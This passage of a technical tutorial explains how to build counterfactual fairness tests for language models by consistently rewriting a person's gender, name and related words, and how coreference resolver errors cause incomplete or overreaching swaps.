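# Rewriting people consistently in counterfactual fairness tests: pronouns, titles, linked nouns and coreference errors

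## What a counterfactual fairness test is, and why one changed word is not enough

A counterfactual fairness test checks whether a computer model treats people differently because of their gender, race, religion or some other group they belong to. A tester takes a text about a person, writes a copy in which that person belongs to a different group, runs the model on both and compares the answers. The original and the copy form a *counterfactual pair*, and the person whose group changes is the *focal person*. Suppose a model that screens loan letters approves Mr. Okafor and rejects Mrs. Okafor. The change of gender must have caused the rejection, provided that the two letters are otherwise the same and the model does not answer at random.

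Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, applied the test to language models that grade call-centre workers, whose grades affect their pay and promotion. They took 3,000 real call transcripts, changed the worker's name and pronouns (along with a dozen other things, such as politeness and past scores), and gave the results to 18 models. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no judgments reversed. However, one of their examples of a gender change replaces "Michael" with "Priya", which also changes the worker's apparent ethnicity. If a judgment reverses on that pair, nobody can tell which change caused the reversal.

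### From people to words

The idea comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who were thinking about insurance and policing rather than text. A decision is fair to an individual, on their definition, if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ and } a'$$

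Here *a* is the person's actual value of the protected attribute, such as race, and *a′* is some other value. *x* is everything else on record about the person. *Ŷ* is the model's prediction when the attribute is set to the value in the subscript, and *y* is any answer the model could give. Both sides describe the same person, with the same *x* and *a*. On the right-hand side, the tester sets the attribute to *a′*, holds the person's unrecorded background fixed, and works out what else would have been different.

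Kusner and colleagues use a car insurance example to show why that last step matters. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If a driver's race changes while their aggressiveness stays fixed, the colour of their car changes too, and so does the premium. The insurer's formula is therefore unfair even though it never uses race. A tester who changed the race on the form but left the car red would see the same premium twice and pass the formula as fair.

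Pronouns and titles are like the red car. They depend on the person's gender, though through grammar rather than taste, so when the gender changes, they must change too.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, brought the idea to text. They had a classifier that scores internet comments for toxicity, and it gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their criterion, *counterfactual token fairness*, requires that the two scores lie within some small tolerance ε of each other:

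$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

(A token is a word or piece of a word, as the model reads it.) To make the copy *x′* from the text *x*, a program picks two identity words and replaces every occurrence of either with the other. The method involves no causal model and no attempt to imagine a different person. Garg and colleagues count this as an advantage, since some social scientists doubt that anyone can coherently change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same, whereas changing a word is well defined.

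Changing one word works well for "gay" and "straight" because English adjectives do not change form to agree with other words. But "Christians go to church" needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues measured their gaps only on inputs of at most ten tokens, where a substitution is more likely to make sense, and they listed multiple references to an identity group among the problems still to solve. Even when one change is enough, some pairs should not get equal scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight".

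### The flip rate

Toxicity scores are continuous, but many models return a verdict such as yes or no. For these the usual measure is the *flip rate*, the share of counterfactual pairs on which the model gives two different answers. Writing *x̃* for the rewritten copy of *x*, and *X* for the set of original texts:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : f(x) \neq f(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}$$

Say a tester has 200 film reviews that mention an actress, and rewrites each to mention an actor. A classifier labels both versions of each review positive or negative. The labels differ on 12 of the 200 pairs, so the flip rate is 6%.

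Real values are often about that size. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula under the name "fairscore". It reports a rate of 7.60% for RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019, when judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Fine-tuning the model on demographically rewritten examples lowered the rate to 3.22%. With differences this small, a few dozen badly rewritten texts in a thousand could affect the result as much as the effect the tester wants to measure.

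The flip rate does not show which group the flips disadvantage. Twelve flips against women give a rate of 6%, and so do six against women and six against men. The rate also does not identify a cause. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of how language models simulate different groups' susceptibility to misinformation, cautions that flips do not uniquely measure stereotyping and that a low rate does not guarantee fairness. Finally, calculating the rate requires answers that a program can compare. Two free-text replies may differ in a name or a pronoun and still give the same answer, so *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) calls for similar behaviour on the task instead of identical wording.

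### Who the words refer to

To rewrite a person consistently, one has to know which words in the text are about that person. Linguists have a vocabulary for this, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce it with a news item about an executive called Victoria Chen. The item calls her "Victoria Chen", then "her", then "the 38-year-old", then "she". Each of these is a *mention*, meaning a word or phrase that refers to someone or something. All the mentions that refer to the same person make up a *coreference chain*. A *coreference resolver* is a program that takes a text and sorts its mentions into chains. (How resolvers do this, and how often they fail, comes later.)

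To turn Victoria Chen into a man, a rewrite must change the name, "her" and "she" in her chain, but it can keep "the 38-year-old". A rewrite that misses a necessary change is an *incomplete swap*. *BiasFinder* (Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example from a film review, in which a man named Jake enters a mine with all "his" knowledge of the outdoors, and "he" fails to see the danger. If Jake becomes Julia, both pronouns have to change with the name, or the text stops making sense.

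A reader would notice if Julia had "his" knowledge of the outdoors, or at least wonder who "he" was. Cases that nobody would notice are more troublesome.

### Mrs. Reed and the nurse

Take this text:

> Mrs. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home. The nurse said she would call him.

Almost everyone reads it the same way. Mrs. Reed has a son, he will drive Mrs. Reed home, and the nurse will call the son. Now suppose that a tester wants to make Mrs. Reed a man, and that a simple program changes the title:

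> Mr. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home. The nurse said she would call him.

This sentence is grammatical, but its meaning has changed. "Her" cannot refer to Mr. Reed, so the reader takes it to mean the nurse, the only woman available, and now the nurse's son will drive the nurse home. Mr. Reed is just passing on news about the nurse's family, and the reader can't tell whether he has a ride home. A hospital model that answers the question "Does the patient have a way home?" should answer "yes" for the original and "unclear" for the copy. The test will record a flip even though both answers are correct.

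A grammar checker will not catch this error. It can flag "The man speaks to herself", the sort of output that Asyrofi and colleagues designed their program to avoid, because the mismatch breaks a rule inside the sentence. In the Reed text, the presence of a second woman means that every pronoun still has somebody to refer to, but it is the wrong person.

The full swap changes three words:

> Mr. Reed told the nurse that his son would drive him home. The nurse said she would call him.

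This is correct because the same people do the same things, but the last "him" is now harder to interpret. In the original it could only mean the son, who was the only male in the text, whereas the new version has two males. The table lists everyone in the text whom each pronoun could mean, judging only by gender and sentence grammar and assuming the nurse is a woman.

| Pronoun | Original | Only "Mrs." changed | Full swap |
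|---|---|---|---|
| her/his (son) | Mrs. Reed or the nurse | the nurse | Mr. Reed |
| (drive) her/him | Mrs. Reed or the nurse | the nurse | Mr. Reed |
| she | the nurse or Mrs. Reed | the nurse | the nurse |
| (call) him | the son | Mr. Reed or the nurse's son | Mr. Reed or his son |

So the correct rewrite makes three pronouns clearer and one less clear. In the original, readers resolve the ambiguous pronouns by habit. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people tend to take a pronoun as referring to the subject of the previous sentence, and to someone recently mentioned. In the full swap, the subject habit would lead readers to take the last "him" as Mr. Reed, while common sense would lead them to the son, who has the car.

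There is decent evidence that this sort of change affects human readers. *Resolution of Null and Overt Pronouns in Catalan* (Bel, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in English by Arnold and colleagues. Listeners quickly found the character who matched the pronoun when the two characters differed in gender, but when both had the same gender, they first settled on whoever came first in the story, even if the rest of the sentence favoured the other. The experiment used the subject pronouns "he" and "she", so applying its results to Mrs. Reed's "him" is an analogy. *Assessing Distinct Cognitive Workload Levels Associated with Unambiguous and Ambiguous Pronoun Resolutions* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2022), a small study of 17 Chinese speakers, found that people took longer to answer when gender did not settle whom a pronoun meant.

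*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 1,930 short sentences about two people. Half the sentences were ambiguous, and half had a verb that favoured one reading. Human annotators agreed on the same answer for 21.6% of the clearer sentences but only 9.4% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o repeated its answer across three runs for 43.5% of the clearer sentences and 40.4% of the ambiguous ones, and the difference for Llama was just as small. A tester therefore cannot count on a model's answers becoming less consistent when a rewrite makes the text ambiguous, because the model may simply pick a person and continue.

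Shore and colleagues also found that, on the clearer sentences, GPT-4o confidently chose the intended person 52.3% of the time when the names and pronouns were male and 34.9% when they were female. For Llama, the figures were 47.9% and 29.3%, while people showed hardly any gap. Newer models may well do better. But where such a gap exists, it is a problem for the whole method, because even a flawless swap from "he" to "she" can change the model's answer by causing it to confuse who is who. That could fairly be called a gender bias, but it is different from the one a tester has in mind when asking whether a model rates women lower.

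### Why not stick to simple sentences?

The obvious solution is to avoid texts like this. The best-known attempt is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018). It contains 8,640 sentences, made by filling the blanks in 11 sentence templates such as "〈person〉 feels 〈emotion〉". For example, "My daughter feels devastated" is paired with "My son feels devastated". The two differ in one word, and neither mentions anyone else a pronoun could mistakenly refer to. Even so, one template needed a choice between "himself" and "herself", and "she" had to become "her" wherever the person was the object of the verb.

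These plain sentences did reveal bias. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 sentiment analysis systems on them, and most of the systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to one gender or one race. Of the 46 systems that rated anger, 21 scored the female sentences higher and 13 scored the male ones higher. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) notes that templates remain among the most widely used bias tests, largely because they require few resources and are easy to use.

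Templates cover only a small range of cases. Asyrofi and colleagues object that 11 templates are too few and too simple to reveal much of what a system might do, and they build their own tests from real reviews instead. Some evidence also suggests that templates exaggerate differences between groups. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures how far apart a model's internal representations place texts about different groups. The separation was roughly half as large on natural-sounding paraphrases as on templates, and for gender in Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The paper measured internal representations rather than the model's answers, so this does not show that flip rates would shrink in the same way.

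Developers could also tune a model to a published template, so that it looks unbiased only under that exact wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked two commercial models for this by rewording the prompts and found no sign of it. However, the rewording did change how often one of the models refused to answer. In one setting, its refusals rose from 10% to 61%.

The case for real text is mainly that it covers what people use these models on. They use them on call transcripts, medical notes and letters, where several people appear and each is mentioned repeatedly, rather than on sentences like "I saw my aunt in the market". Qian and colleagues print a five-sentence passage about Queen Victoria, which a human rewriter turned into one about King Victor. By a count of the two versions, 17 words change. Qian and colleagues write that rule-based programs often handle such chains of pronouns incompletely,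 but the human rewriter changed every word that needed changing and correctly left alone the "her" that refers to Victoria's mother. Even so, the last sentence, about Albert, became harder to follow. It now mentions "the future role he would have to play as his husband", where "he" is Albert and "his" is Victor, and the next "he" is Victor again. The original was clearer because it used "he" for Albert and "she" for Victoria.

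## Deciding what must change and what must stay

A *one-person swap* changes one person's gender and leaves everyone else's as it was. The person who turned Queen Victoria into King Victor was told to make this kind of swap, so Albert remained a man and a husband. A *whole-text swap* would have changed every gendered word in the passage, whoever it referred to, and given King Victor a wife. Before rewriting anything, a tester has to choose between the two and decide how to handle names, spouses, pregnancies and famous people. These choices determine what the flip rate measures, so if they are wrong, the rate will be misleading even if a program carries them out perfectly.

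### One person or everyone?

The main advantage of a whole-text swap is that nobody has to work out which person each gendered word refers to. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares the triage advice of language models with that of physicians, uses a language model to do the swap. A short prompt tells the model to invert the patient's apparent gender by changing pronouns, phrases like "52-year-old male", the "28F" that Reddit users write for a 28-year-old woman, and nouns such as "mother" and "wife". Many clinical texts mention only the patient, and for those, swapping the whole text gives the same result as swapping only the words that refer to the patient. But if a woman writes that her mother had a stroke at 50, a whole-text swap produces a man whose father had a stroke at 50, which changes the family history as well as the patient's gender.

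A whole-text swap also keeps people as easy to tell apart. In the Mrs. Reed text, it would turn the son into a daughter and the nurse into a man, so "call her" could still mean only one person. It also preserves correct answers that depend on a contrast. Qian and colleagues imagine a model that must judge whether "John saw his aunt" implies "John saw his uncle". The correct answer is no, but if a one-person swap turns the aunt into an uncle, the two sentences become identical and the answer becomes yes. A whole-text swap exchanges the aunt and the uncle, so the answer is still no.

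Swapping every gendered word in a text changes several people, and the relations between them, at once. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), which tests models on gender-swapped medical exam questions, includes a case about a male newborn with an apparent broken collarbone, delivered to a 26-year-old woman. Changing only the baby's sex alters one word and leaves an ordinary case. Changing everyone's sex produces a girl born to a 26-year-old man, and if a model then answers differently, the baby's sex is probably not the reason. The problem is harder to notice in more plausible texts. A model might rate a patient's support at home as weaker because the carer is now a son instead of a daughter, and the tester would wrongly record a bias about the patient.

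A whole-text swap is still the right method for some questions. *Counter-GAP* (2023) tests how well models identify whom a pronoun refers to, not how they treat any one person. It changes every gendered word and swaps the names of the people in a passage, so that Maria takes Tom's place. Because the names are already in the passage, they all come from the same real-world setting.

Lohia (2022), in *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, makes a copy for every combination of changes instead. "He has said in public about women" gives three copies: one with "she", one with "men", and one with both. Comparing them shows which change affected the model's output. Lohia then counts a text as flipped if any of its copies flips, which inflates the rate. If each copy has a 2% chance of flipping at random, a text with three copies has a chance of nearly 6%. Lohia also uses sentence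 structure to separate the people in a text. In "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too", the program alters one clause at a time. That works here because each clause has its own person, but it would fail if the second clause were "and she will meet a friend there".

The one-person swap takes more work, but it is the better choice for testing how a model treats one person. In such a test, changing a word that refers to somebody else is an error, called an *overreaching swap*.

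### Which words count

Most decisions about the focal person's own mentions are easy. The rewrite changes pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", and nouns that state a gender, such as "widow" or "actress". It keeps words that only suggest a gender. If "nurse" became "doctor" whenever a woman became a man, a test could never show how a model treats male nurses. Qian and colleagues left "surgeon" and "pink" alone because their links with gender are only statistical, and they wanted to weaken such links. They also left body parts unchanged to include transgender people, and say that such cases are rare.

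Kinship nouns need more care, because the same word can refer to the focal person or to somebody else. If the focal person is Anna, only "Anna" and "her" change in "Anna called her mother". If the text calls Anna "Tom's mother", that phrase has to become "Tom's father". If the text also mentions Tom's father, the rewritten version will give Tom two fathers.

Some methods change words that have nothing to do with the group. To find more flips, Lohia also replaces words that influence the classifier's decision with their opposites. One copy of "He is a polite white man" is "She is a rude black woman". The method gives this copy the same label as the original, but a sentiment classifier should score a rude person differently from a polite one. The two sentences are a *faulty pair*, meaning a pair that differs in something besides the intended demographic change or in which that change is incomplete.

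### Husbands and wives

Words for partners are the most difficult kinship nouns. In "she saw her husband", "husband" refers to a second person, so changing only the woman's gender gives "he saw his husband". Qian and colleagues wanted this version and worried that their annotators would write "he saw his wife" out of heteronormative habit, but experts who checked 300 of the rewrites found no cases of this. *Sense and Sensitivity* uses "he saw his wife", which changes both people's gender.

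"She saw her husband" can't be rewritten to be about a man without changing something else. "He saw his husband" puts him in a same-sex marriage, so a model biased against gay couples could change its prediction even if it treated men and women alike. "He saw his wife" keeps the marriage between a man and a woman but changes the spouse's gender too.

A tester can separate these effects by running all four combinations. Imagine a model that scores people who want to adopt a child, and gives these made-up scores out of 100:

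| | has a husband | has a wife |
|---|---|---|
| She | 70 | 58 |
| He | 60 | 72 |

Starting from the woman with a husband, the one-person swap lowers the score by 10 points and the whole-text swap raises it by 2. To find the effect of the applicant's own gender, take the change from "she" to "he" in each column and average the two:

$$\frac{(60-70)+(72-58)}{2} = 2$$

The effect of being in a same-sex couple is the average of the two same-sex scores minus the average of the other two:

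$$\frac{60+58}{2}-\frac{70+72}{2} = -12$$

So this model slightly favours men and heavily penalises same-sex couples. A tester who ran only the one-person swap would report a bias against men.

Writing "spouse" in both versions takes less work and makes the two texts differ in only one person, though a model may still assume that a man's spouse is a woman. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach to the patient. Clinicians wrote the cases with placeholders for sex words and pronouns, which are filled in to give a male, female or neutral version.

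### Names

Early word-swapping programs mostly avoided names. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) leaves a gendered word unchanged if it is in the same coreference chain as a proper noun. As *It's All in the Name* (2019) explains, this rule stops "Elizabeth … she … queen" from becoming "Elizabeth … he … king". But the rule also exempts nearly everyone who has a name, and in real documents that includes most of the people worth testing. *It's All in the Name* therefore swaps first names too. According to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), the method pairs names by how common they are and how strongly they are associated with one gender in US Social Security data.

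Ignoring names leads to incomplete swaps. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used a plain word list, and 22 of the 500 rewritten sentences checked were bad. Most had a pronoun that no longer fitted, often because a man's name now went with "she".

A name can suggest race as well as gender, so the new name has to suggest the same race as the old one. Replacing Michael with Priya in the call-centre test changed both. A model may also respond to a name separately from the word "male" or "female".

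In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,368 short cases from the records of a Boston emergency department and had five language models rate each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They added first names that fitted each patient's gender and race, because the records contained no names. In the main test, they changed the gender and the name together, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became "DeShawn, 59-year-old male", with the same symptoms, vital signs and medications.

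Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1 Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super. Young and Matthews also report a direction ratio, the number of flips that made the female version less urgent divided by the number that made the male version less urgent. The ratio should be about 1 if a model's flips favor neither gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 2.15 and Gemini 3 Flash 1.34, while the other three models scored between 0.92 and 1.11. On chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version less urgent in 91 flips and the male version less urgent in 10.

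The direction ratio is much more informative than the flip rate. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should leave two identical texts. DeepSeek still gave different ratings on 11.9% of these pairs, compared with 12.0% in the main test, and Nemotron did so on 63.5%. These models' ratings apparently often change even when the text doesn't, so their flip rates are very weak evidence about the effect of gender. But DeepSeek's flips on the stripped texts split evenly, with a ratio of 1.00, and its tilt against women appeared only when the text included the patient's details.

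To separate the cues, Young and Matthews ran two variants on DeepSeek and Gemini. The first changed the gender and any pronouns but kept the name. The second changed only the name, using another of the same gender and race.

| What changes | Example | DeepSeek flip rate | DeepSeek direction ratio | Gemini flip rate | Gemini direction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | Keisha, female → DeShawn, male | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
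| Gender only | Keisha, female → Keisha, male | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only | Keisha, female → Aaliyah, female | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

In DeepSeek, changing the gender word alone disadvantages women, and changing the name to match increases the disadvantage. In Gemini, the disadvantage appears only when both change. Young and Matthews conclude that opposite mechanisms produce the same bias in the two models.

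The DeepSeek half of that conclusion is better supported. Young and Matthews ran Gemini's variants through a different online service from its main test, and the number of outputs suggests that they compared the variants with the main test's ratings of the originals. If so, a difference between the services could explain why replacing Keisha with Aaliyah flipped 18.5% of Gemini's ratings. Their check for randomness, in which Gemini changed 2 of 499 ratings on a second run, cannot rule this out because it used the same service both times.

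The name-only variant also always swaps names within the same gender. The experiment never compares "Keisha, female" with "DeShawn, female", so it does not show the effect of a man's name by itself.

The DeepSeek results are a good reason to change the name and the gender together in the main test. A tester who changed only the gender would have found a ratio of 1.57 and underestimated the bias. Variants that change only one cue are worth running as extras to find out where a bias comes from.

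### When the answer should change

Some texts should get a different answer after the swap, and counting those changes as flips penalises a model for answering correctly. The clearest examples are biological. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from the records before sampling. They also left 22 cases unpaired because these involved pregnancy or the ovaries, cervix, testicles or prostate.

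Often, though, a patient's sex only changes the odds of a diagnosis. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain low in the abdomen might have an ectopic pregnancy, which is an emergency, and a man could not. So a model may be right to rate her case as more urgent than that of a man with the same symptoms.

A clinician should probably decide which of these cases belong in the test, because language models, at least those of 2025, were unreliable at it. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) gave each model a female, male or unspecified persona, then asked it whether the patient's gender was relevant to a case and whether it was necessary. In neurology, Llama 3.1 8B called gender relevant in 0%, 33.3% or 50% of cases, depending on the persona, while GPT-4.1 did so in 16.7% of cases with all three. But in infectious diseases, with an unspecified persona, GPT-4.1 called gender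 relevant in 20% of cases and necessary in 40%, which is inconsistent because gender can't be necessary to a case without being relevant to it.

Outside medicine, the problem is usually social meaning. Garg and colleagues call pairs like "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" *asymmetric counterfactuals*. When they ignored the asymmetry and trained a classifier to give both versions of a comment nearly the same score, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught. One author judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, compared with none of the 20 comments that only the new classifier got right. Garg and colleagues focused their analysis on non-toxic comments, where they expected fewer such pairs, but even a harmless mention of "black power" can turn into "white power".

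Rewriting texts about famous people makes test results hard to interpret because models know facts about them. A model that rejects a statement about King Victor may be correcting the history rather than disfavouring men. Qian and colleagues checked 300 rewrites and found that 44.7% changed a fact about the real world. They accepted this for training data but warn against using such rewrites for tasks like detecting misinformation. For a fairness test, it is simplest to leave out texts about well-known people.

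A tester can handle all these cases by deciding, before running the model, what a correct pair of answers would look like. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does so for 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ in gender or race, using three labels:

| Label | Correct behaviour | Example | All pairs | Pairs from health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same answer to both versions | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 (67%) | 881 |
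| Dependent | An answer that uses the demographic information | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 (15%) | 87 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 (18%) | 176 |

A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the answer has to list different people, if the group changes a health or other risk, or if the request is for a resource that differs between groups. Even a flawless, unbiased model would have to give different answers to the two versions in at least 379 of the 2,582 pairs. If a tester treated every pair as invariant, that model would have a flip rate of at least 14.7%, which is higher than most of the rates in the triage test.

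A language model assigned the labels, following a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. It had to name the specific content that should differ before calling a pair dependent. The paper acknowledges that the scheme rests on contestable judgments about when demographics should matter. But a tester who calculates a single flip rate over all pairs also makes such a judgment, by assuming that demographics should never matter.

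### Race, religion and age

English marks race mainly with names and adjectives, not pronouns, and the adjectives have other meanings. In examples from Qian and colleagues, a program turns "a white shirt" into "an Asian shirt", and a white chess pawn changes colour. Some earlier programs avoided this by leaving "black" and "white" out of their word lists, which removed two of the groups that testers most want to compare. It is better to keep the words and protect phrases where they don't describe people, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does with "Black Friday" and "white wine". Even when the word does describe people, the rewrite can be unusable. Qian and colleagues removed 43 rewrites from their data because they contained terms like "black-trash", a new slur made from "white-trash".

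Some of their annotators marked the nationality "Australian" as a race, and replacing it with "Black" assumes that no Australian is Black. Garg and colleagues make a similar mistake when they give "Asian" and "American" as an example of a substitution, since millions of people are both.

Religion affects more of a text than gender does, as "Christians go to church" showed. Lohia points out that changing one word in a sentence about a statue of Christ can put a statue of Vishnu in a church. It is hard to say how far the changes should go, for example whether Sunday should become Saturday if the church becomes a synagogue. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, everything that results from belonging to the group would change, perhaps even the person's neighbourhood and income, but nobody can work those out from a text. A workable rule is to change whatever would be contradictory or plainly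 odd if it stayed, keep everything else, and record which kinds of detail were changed and which were kept.

Age is harder to change because it involves arithmetic. One text in Qian and colleagues' data is about a two-year-old granddaughter whose parents were at college from 2003 to 2007. If she were 40, she would have been born before her parents went to college, so the college dates would have to change too. In another, an eleven-year-old has the strength to rival "most boys my age". The human rewriter made the speaker eighteen and kept "boys", while a trained model chose twenty and "men". Age also often affects the right answer, especially in medicine, so many of the pairs would be dependent.

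### A specification for one note

A hospital wants to know whether its triage model would rate the patient in this invented note as equally urgent if she were a man.

> Mrs. Denise Carter, 62, is a Black retired nurse with chest pain. Her husband drove her here. White cell count is normal, as was her last mammogram. Her daughter is a doctor, and she wants a call with the results.

The tester would write down the following before anyone, or any program, edits the text:

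| Matter to settle | Decision | Effect on this note |
|---|---|---|
| Focal person | The patient | Mrs. Carter |
| Attribute | Gender, from woman to man; race and age stay | "Black" and "62" stay |
| Scope | One-person swap | The daughter stays a daughter, and the "she" in the last sentence stays |
| Pronouns, titles and gendered nouns | Change them if they refer to the patient | "Mrs." and three uses of "her" change |
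| Name | Change it to one of the other gender, from the same racial group and about as common | "Denise" becomes "Marcus"; the surname stays |
| Single-cue variants | Run them as extras, outside the main score | "Denise Carter, male" |
| Words for couples | Make them neutral in both versions | "Husband" becomes "spouse" |
| Occupations | Keep | "Nurse" and "doctor" stay |
| Sex-linked facts | Drop the whole note if they bear on the question; otherwise delete them from both versions | The mammogram goes |
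| Group words with another meaning | Keep | "White cell count" stays |
| Famous people | Drop the note | None here |
| Correct behaviour | Invariant, if a clinician agrees | Same urgency for both |

Two of these decisions alter the original as well as the copy. The version that goes to the model is:

> Mrs. Denise Carter, 62, is a Black retired nurse with chest pain. Her spouse drove her here. White cell count is normal. Her daughter is a doctor, and she wants a call with the results.

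Its counterpart differs in five words:

> Mr. Marcus Carter, 62, is a Black retired nurse with chest pain. His spouse drove him here. White cell count is normal. His daughter is a doctor, and she wants a call with the results.

A whole-text swap would have needed only a word list, but it would also have changed the daughter to a son. To follow this specification, a program has to identify "she" as the daughter, even though the pronoun could grammatically refer to Mrs. Carter in the original.

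## Finding every mention of the person

A rewriting program usually gets a chain such as Mrs. Carter's from a coreference resolver, so any mistake the resolver makes ends up in the rewritten text.

### How a resolver builds a chain

Resolvers vary in design. Bourgois and Poibeau (2025), in *The Elephant in the Coreference Room*, describe one that is easy to follow, because they built it from separate modules in order to see where errors arise. It reads French novels, but the same steps would work in English:

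1. **Find the mentions.** A neural network marks every phrase that refers to a character, including phrases inside other phrases. "Her son" is one mention and the "her" inside it is another.
2. **List the candidates.** For each mention, the program collects earlier mentions that might refer to the same person, known as candidate *antecedents*. It looks back over 30 mentions for a pronoun and 300 for a name or noun, since comparing every pair in a novel would take too long.
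3. **Score each pair.** A second network receives a numerical representation of the two mentions, along with their gender, grammatical person and distance apart. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be the same person.
4. **Choose a link.** The program links the mention to the candidate with the highest score. If every score is below 0.5, it treats the mention as someone new.
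5. **Form the chains.** Working from left to right, each linked mention joins the chain of its antecedent.

Here is how this might go for the text about Mrs. Reed, with made-up scores:

> Mrs. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home. The nurse said she would call him.

| Mention | Best candidate | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs. Reed | none | – | starts chain A |
| the nurse | Mrs. Reed | 0.04 | starts chain B |
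| her son | the nurse | 0.02 | starts chain C |
| her (son) | Mrs. Reed | 0.81 | joins A |
| (drive) her | her (son) | 0.90 | joins A |
| The nurse | the nurse | 0.97 | joins B |
| she | The nurse | 0.74 | joins B |
| him | her son | 0.93 | joins C |

To make Mrs. Reed a man, a program now only has to change the gendered words in chain A.

The second "her" is linked to Mrs. Reed through the first "her", and most links in a long text work this way. In the three novels that Bourgois and Poibeau annotated, 75% of the mentions are pronouns, and 95% of pronouns come within seven mentions of the last reference to the same person. For names and nouns, the 95% figure is 270 mentions, and the most distant 1% are over 1,700 mentions away. A limit of 300 mentions therefore splits some characters into several people. To partly correct this, the program links two names throughout the book if it always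 links them where they are close together, as with "Sir Ralph Brown" and "Raphael".

### Split chains and merged people

Suppose the first "her" had scored 0.48 with Mrs. Reed and 0.55 with the nurse. It would join the nurse's chain, and the second "her" would follow it. Because of this one wrong link, Mrs. Reed's chain would contain only her name. The program would change "Mrs." to "Mr." but leave both pronouns unchanged, producing the incomplete swap in which the nurse's son drives the nurse home.

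A chain also splits when a mention fails to link to anyone. For example, a letter might call Mrs. Reed "the widow" after a long paragraph about her house. If no candidate reaches 0.5, "the widow" starts a new chain, and every later "she" joins it. The rewritten letter is then about a man before that point and a woman after it, and a reader may well think it describes two people.

The opposite error is merging two people. If "the nurse" had scored 0.52 with Mrs. Reed, both women would be in the same chain, and the second sentence would become "The nurse said he would call him." This would be an overreaching swap because it would also change the nurse's gender.

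The same coreference error can cause an incomplete swap or an overreaching one, depending on whom the tester is changing. Suppose a system wrongly links both uses of "her" to the nurse in "Mrs. Reed told the nurse that her son would drive her home". A test that changes Mrs. Reed's gender would miss both pronouns. A test that changes the nurse's gender would produce "Mrs. Reed told the nurse that his son would drive him home", which turns Mrs. Reed's son into the nurse's son.

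Even perfect chains can miss words that need changing. Bourgois and Poibeau follow the common practice of giving a group such as "my parents" a chain separate from those of its members. If a text calls Mrs. Reed and the nurse "the two women", that phrase is in neither woman's chain, so "women" will remain after Mrs. Reed becomes a man. About 8% of the mentions in the novels are plural. Most are probably words like "they", which can stay, but a rewriter has to check the rest separately.

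### What the usual accuracy score measures

Researchers normally report a resolver's accuracy as its CoNLL F1. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, who ran a contest between resolvers, define it as the plain average of three scores called MUC, B³ and CEAF-e. Each of the three combines precision *P* (how much of what the program found is right) with recall *R* (how much of what it should have found it did find):

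$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Of the three scores, MUC counts the links between mentions, and a chain of ten mentions needs nine of them. B³ measures how much of the chain is right for each mention. CEAF-e matches each real person with at most one predicted chain and measures how well the two overlap.

The example text mentions the focal person, a woman, ten times and another woman five times. The table gives scores, calculated from the standard definitions, for four different mistakes.

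| What the resolver does | MUC | B³ | CEAF-e | CoNLL F1 | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the focal person's chain into two fives | 96 | 80 | 67 | 81 | Half her mentions may stay female |
| Merges the two women | 96 | 71 | 53 | 74 | The other woman changes too |
| Misses two of the focal person's pronouns | 92 | 86 | 94 | 91 | Two pronouns stay female |
| Misses every mention of the other woman | 82 | 80 | 67 | 76 | Correct |

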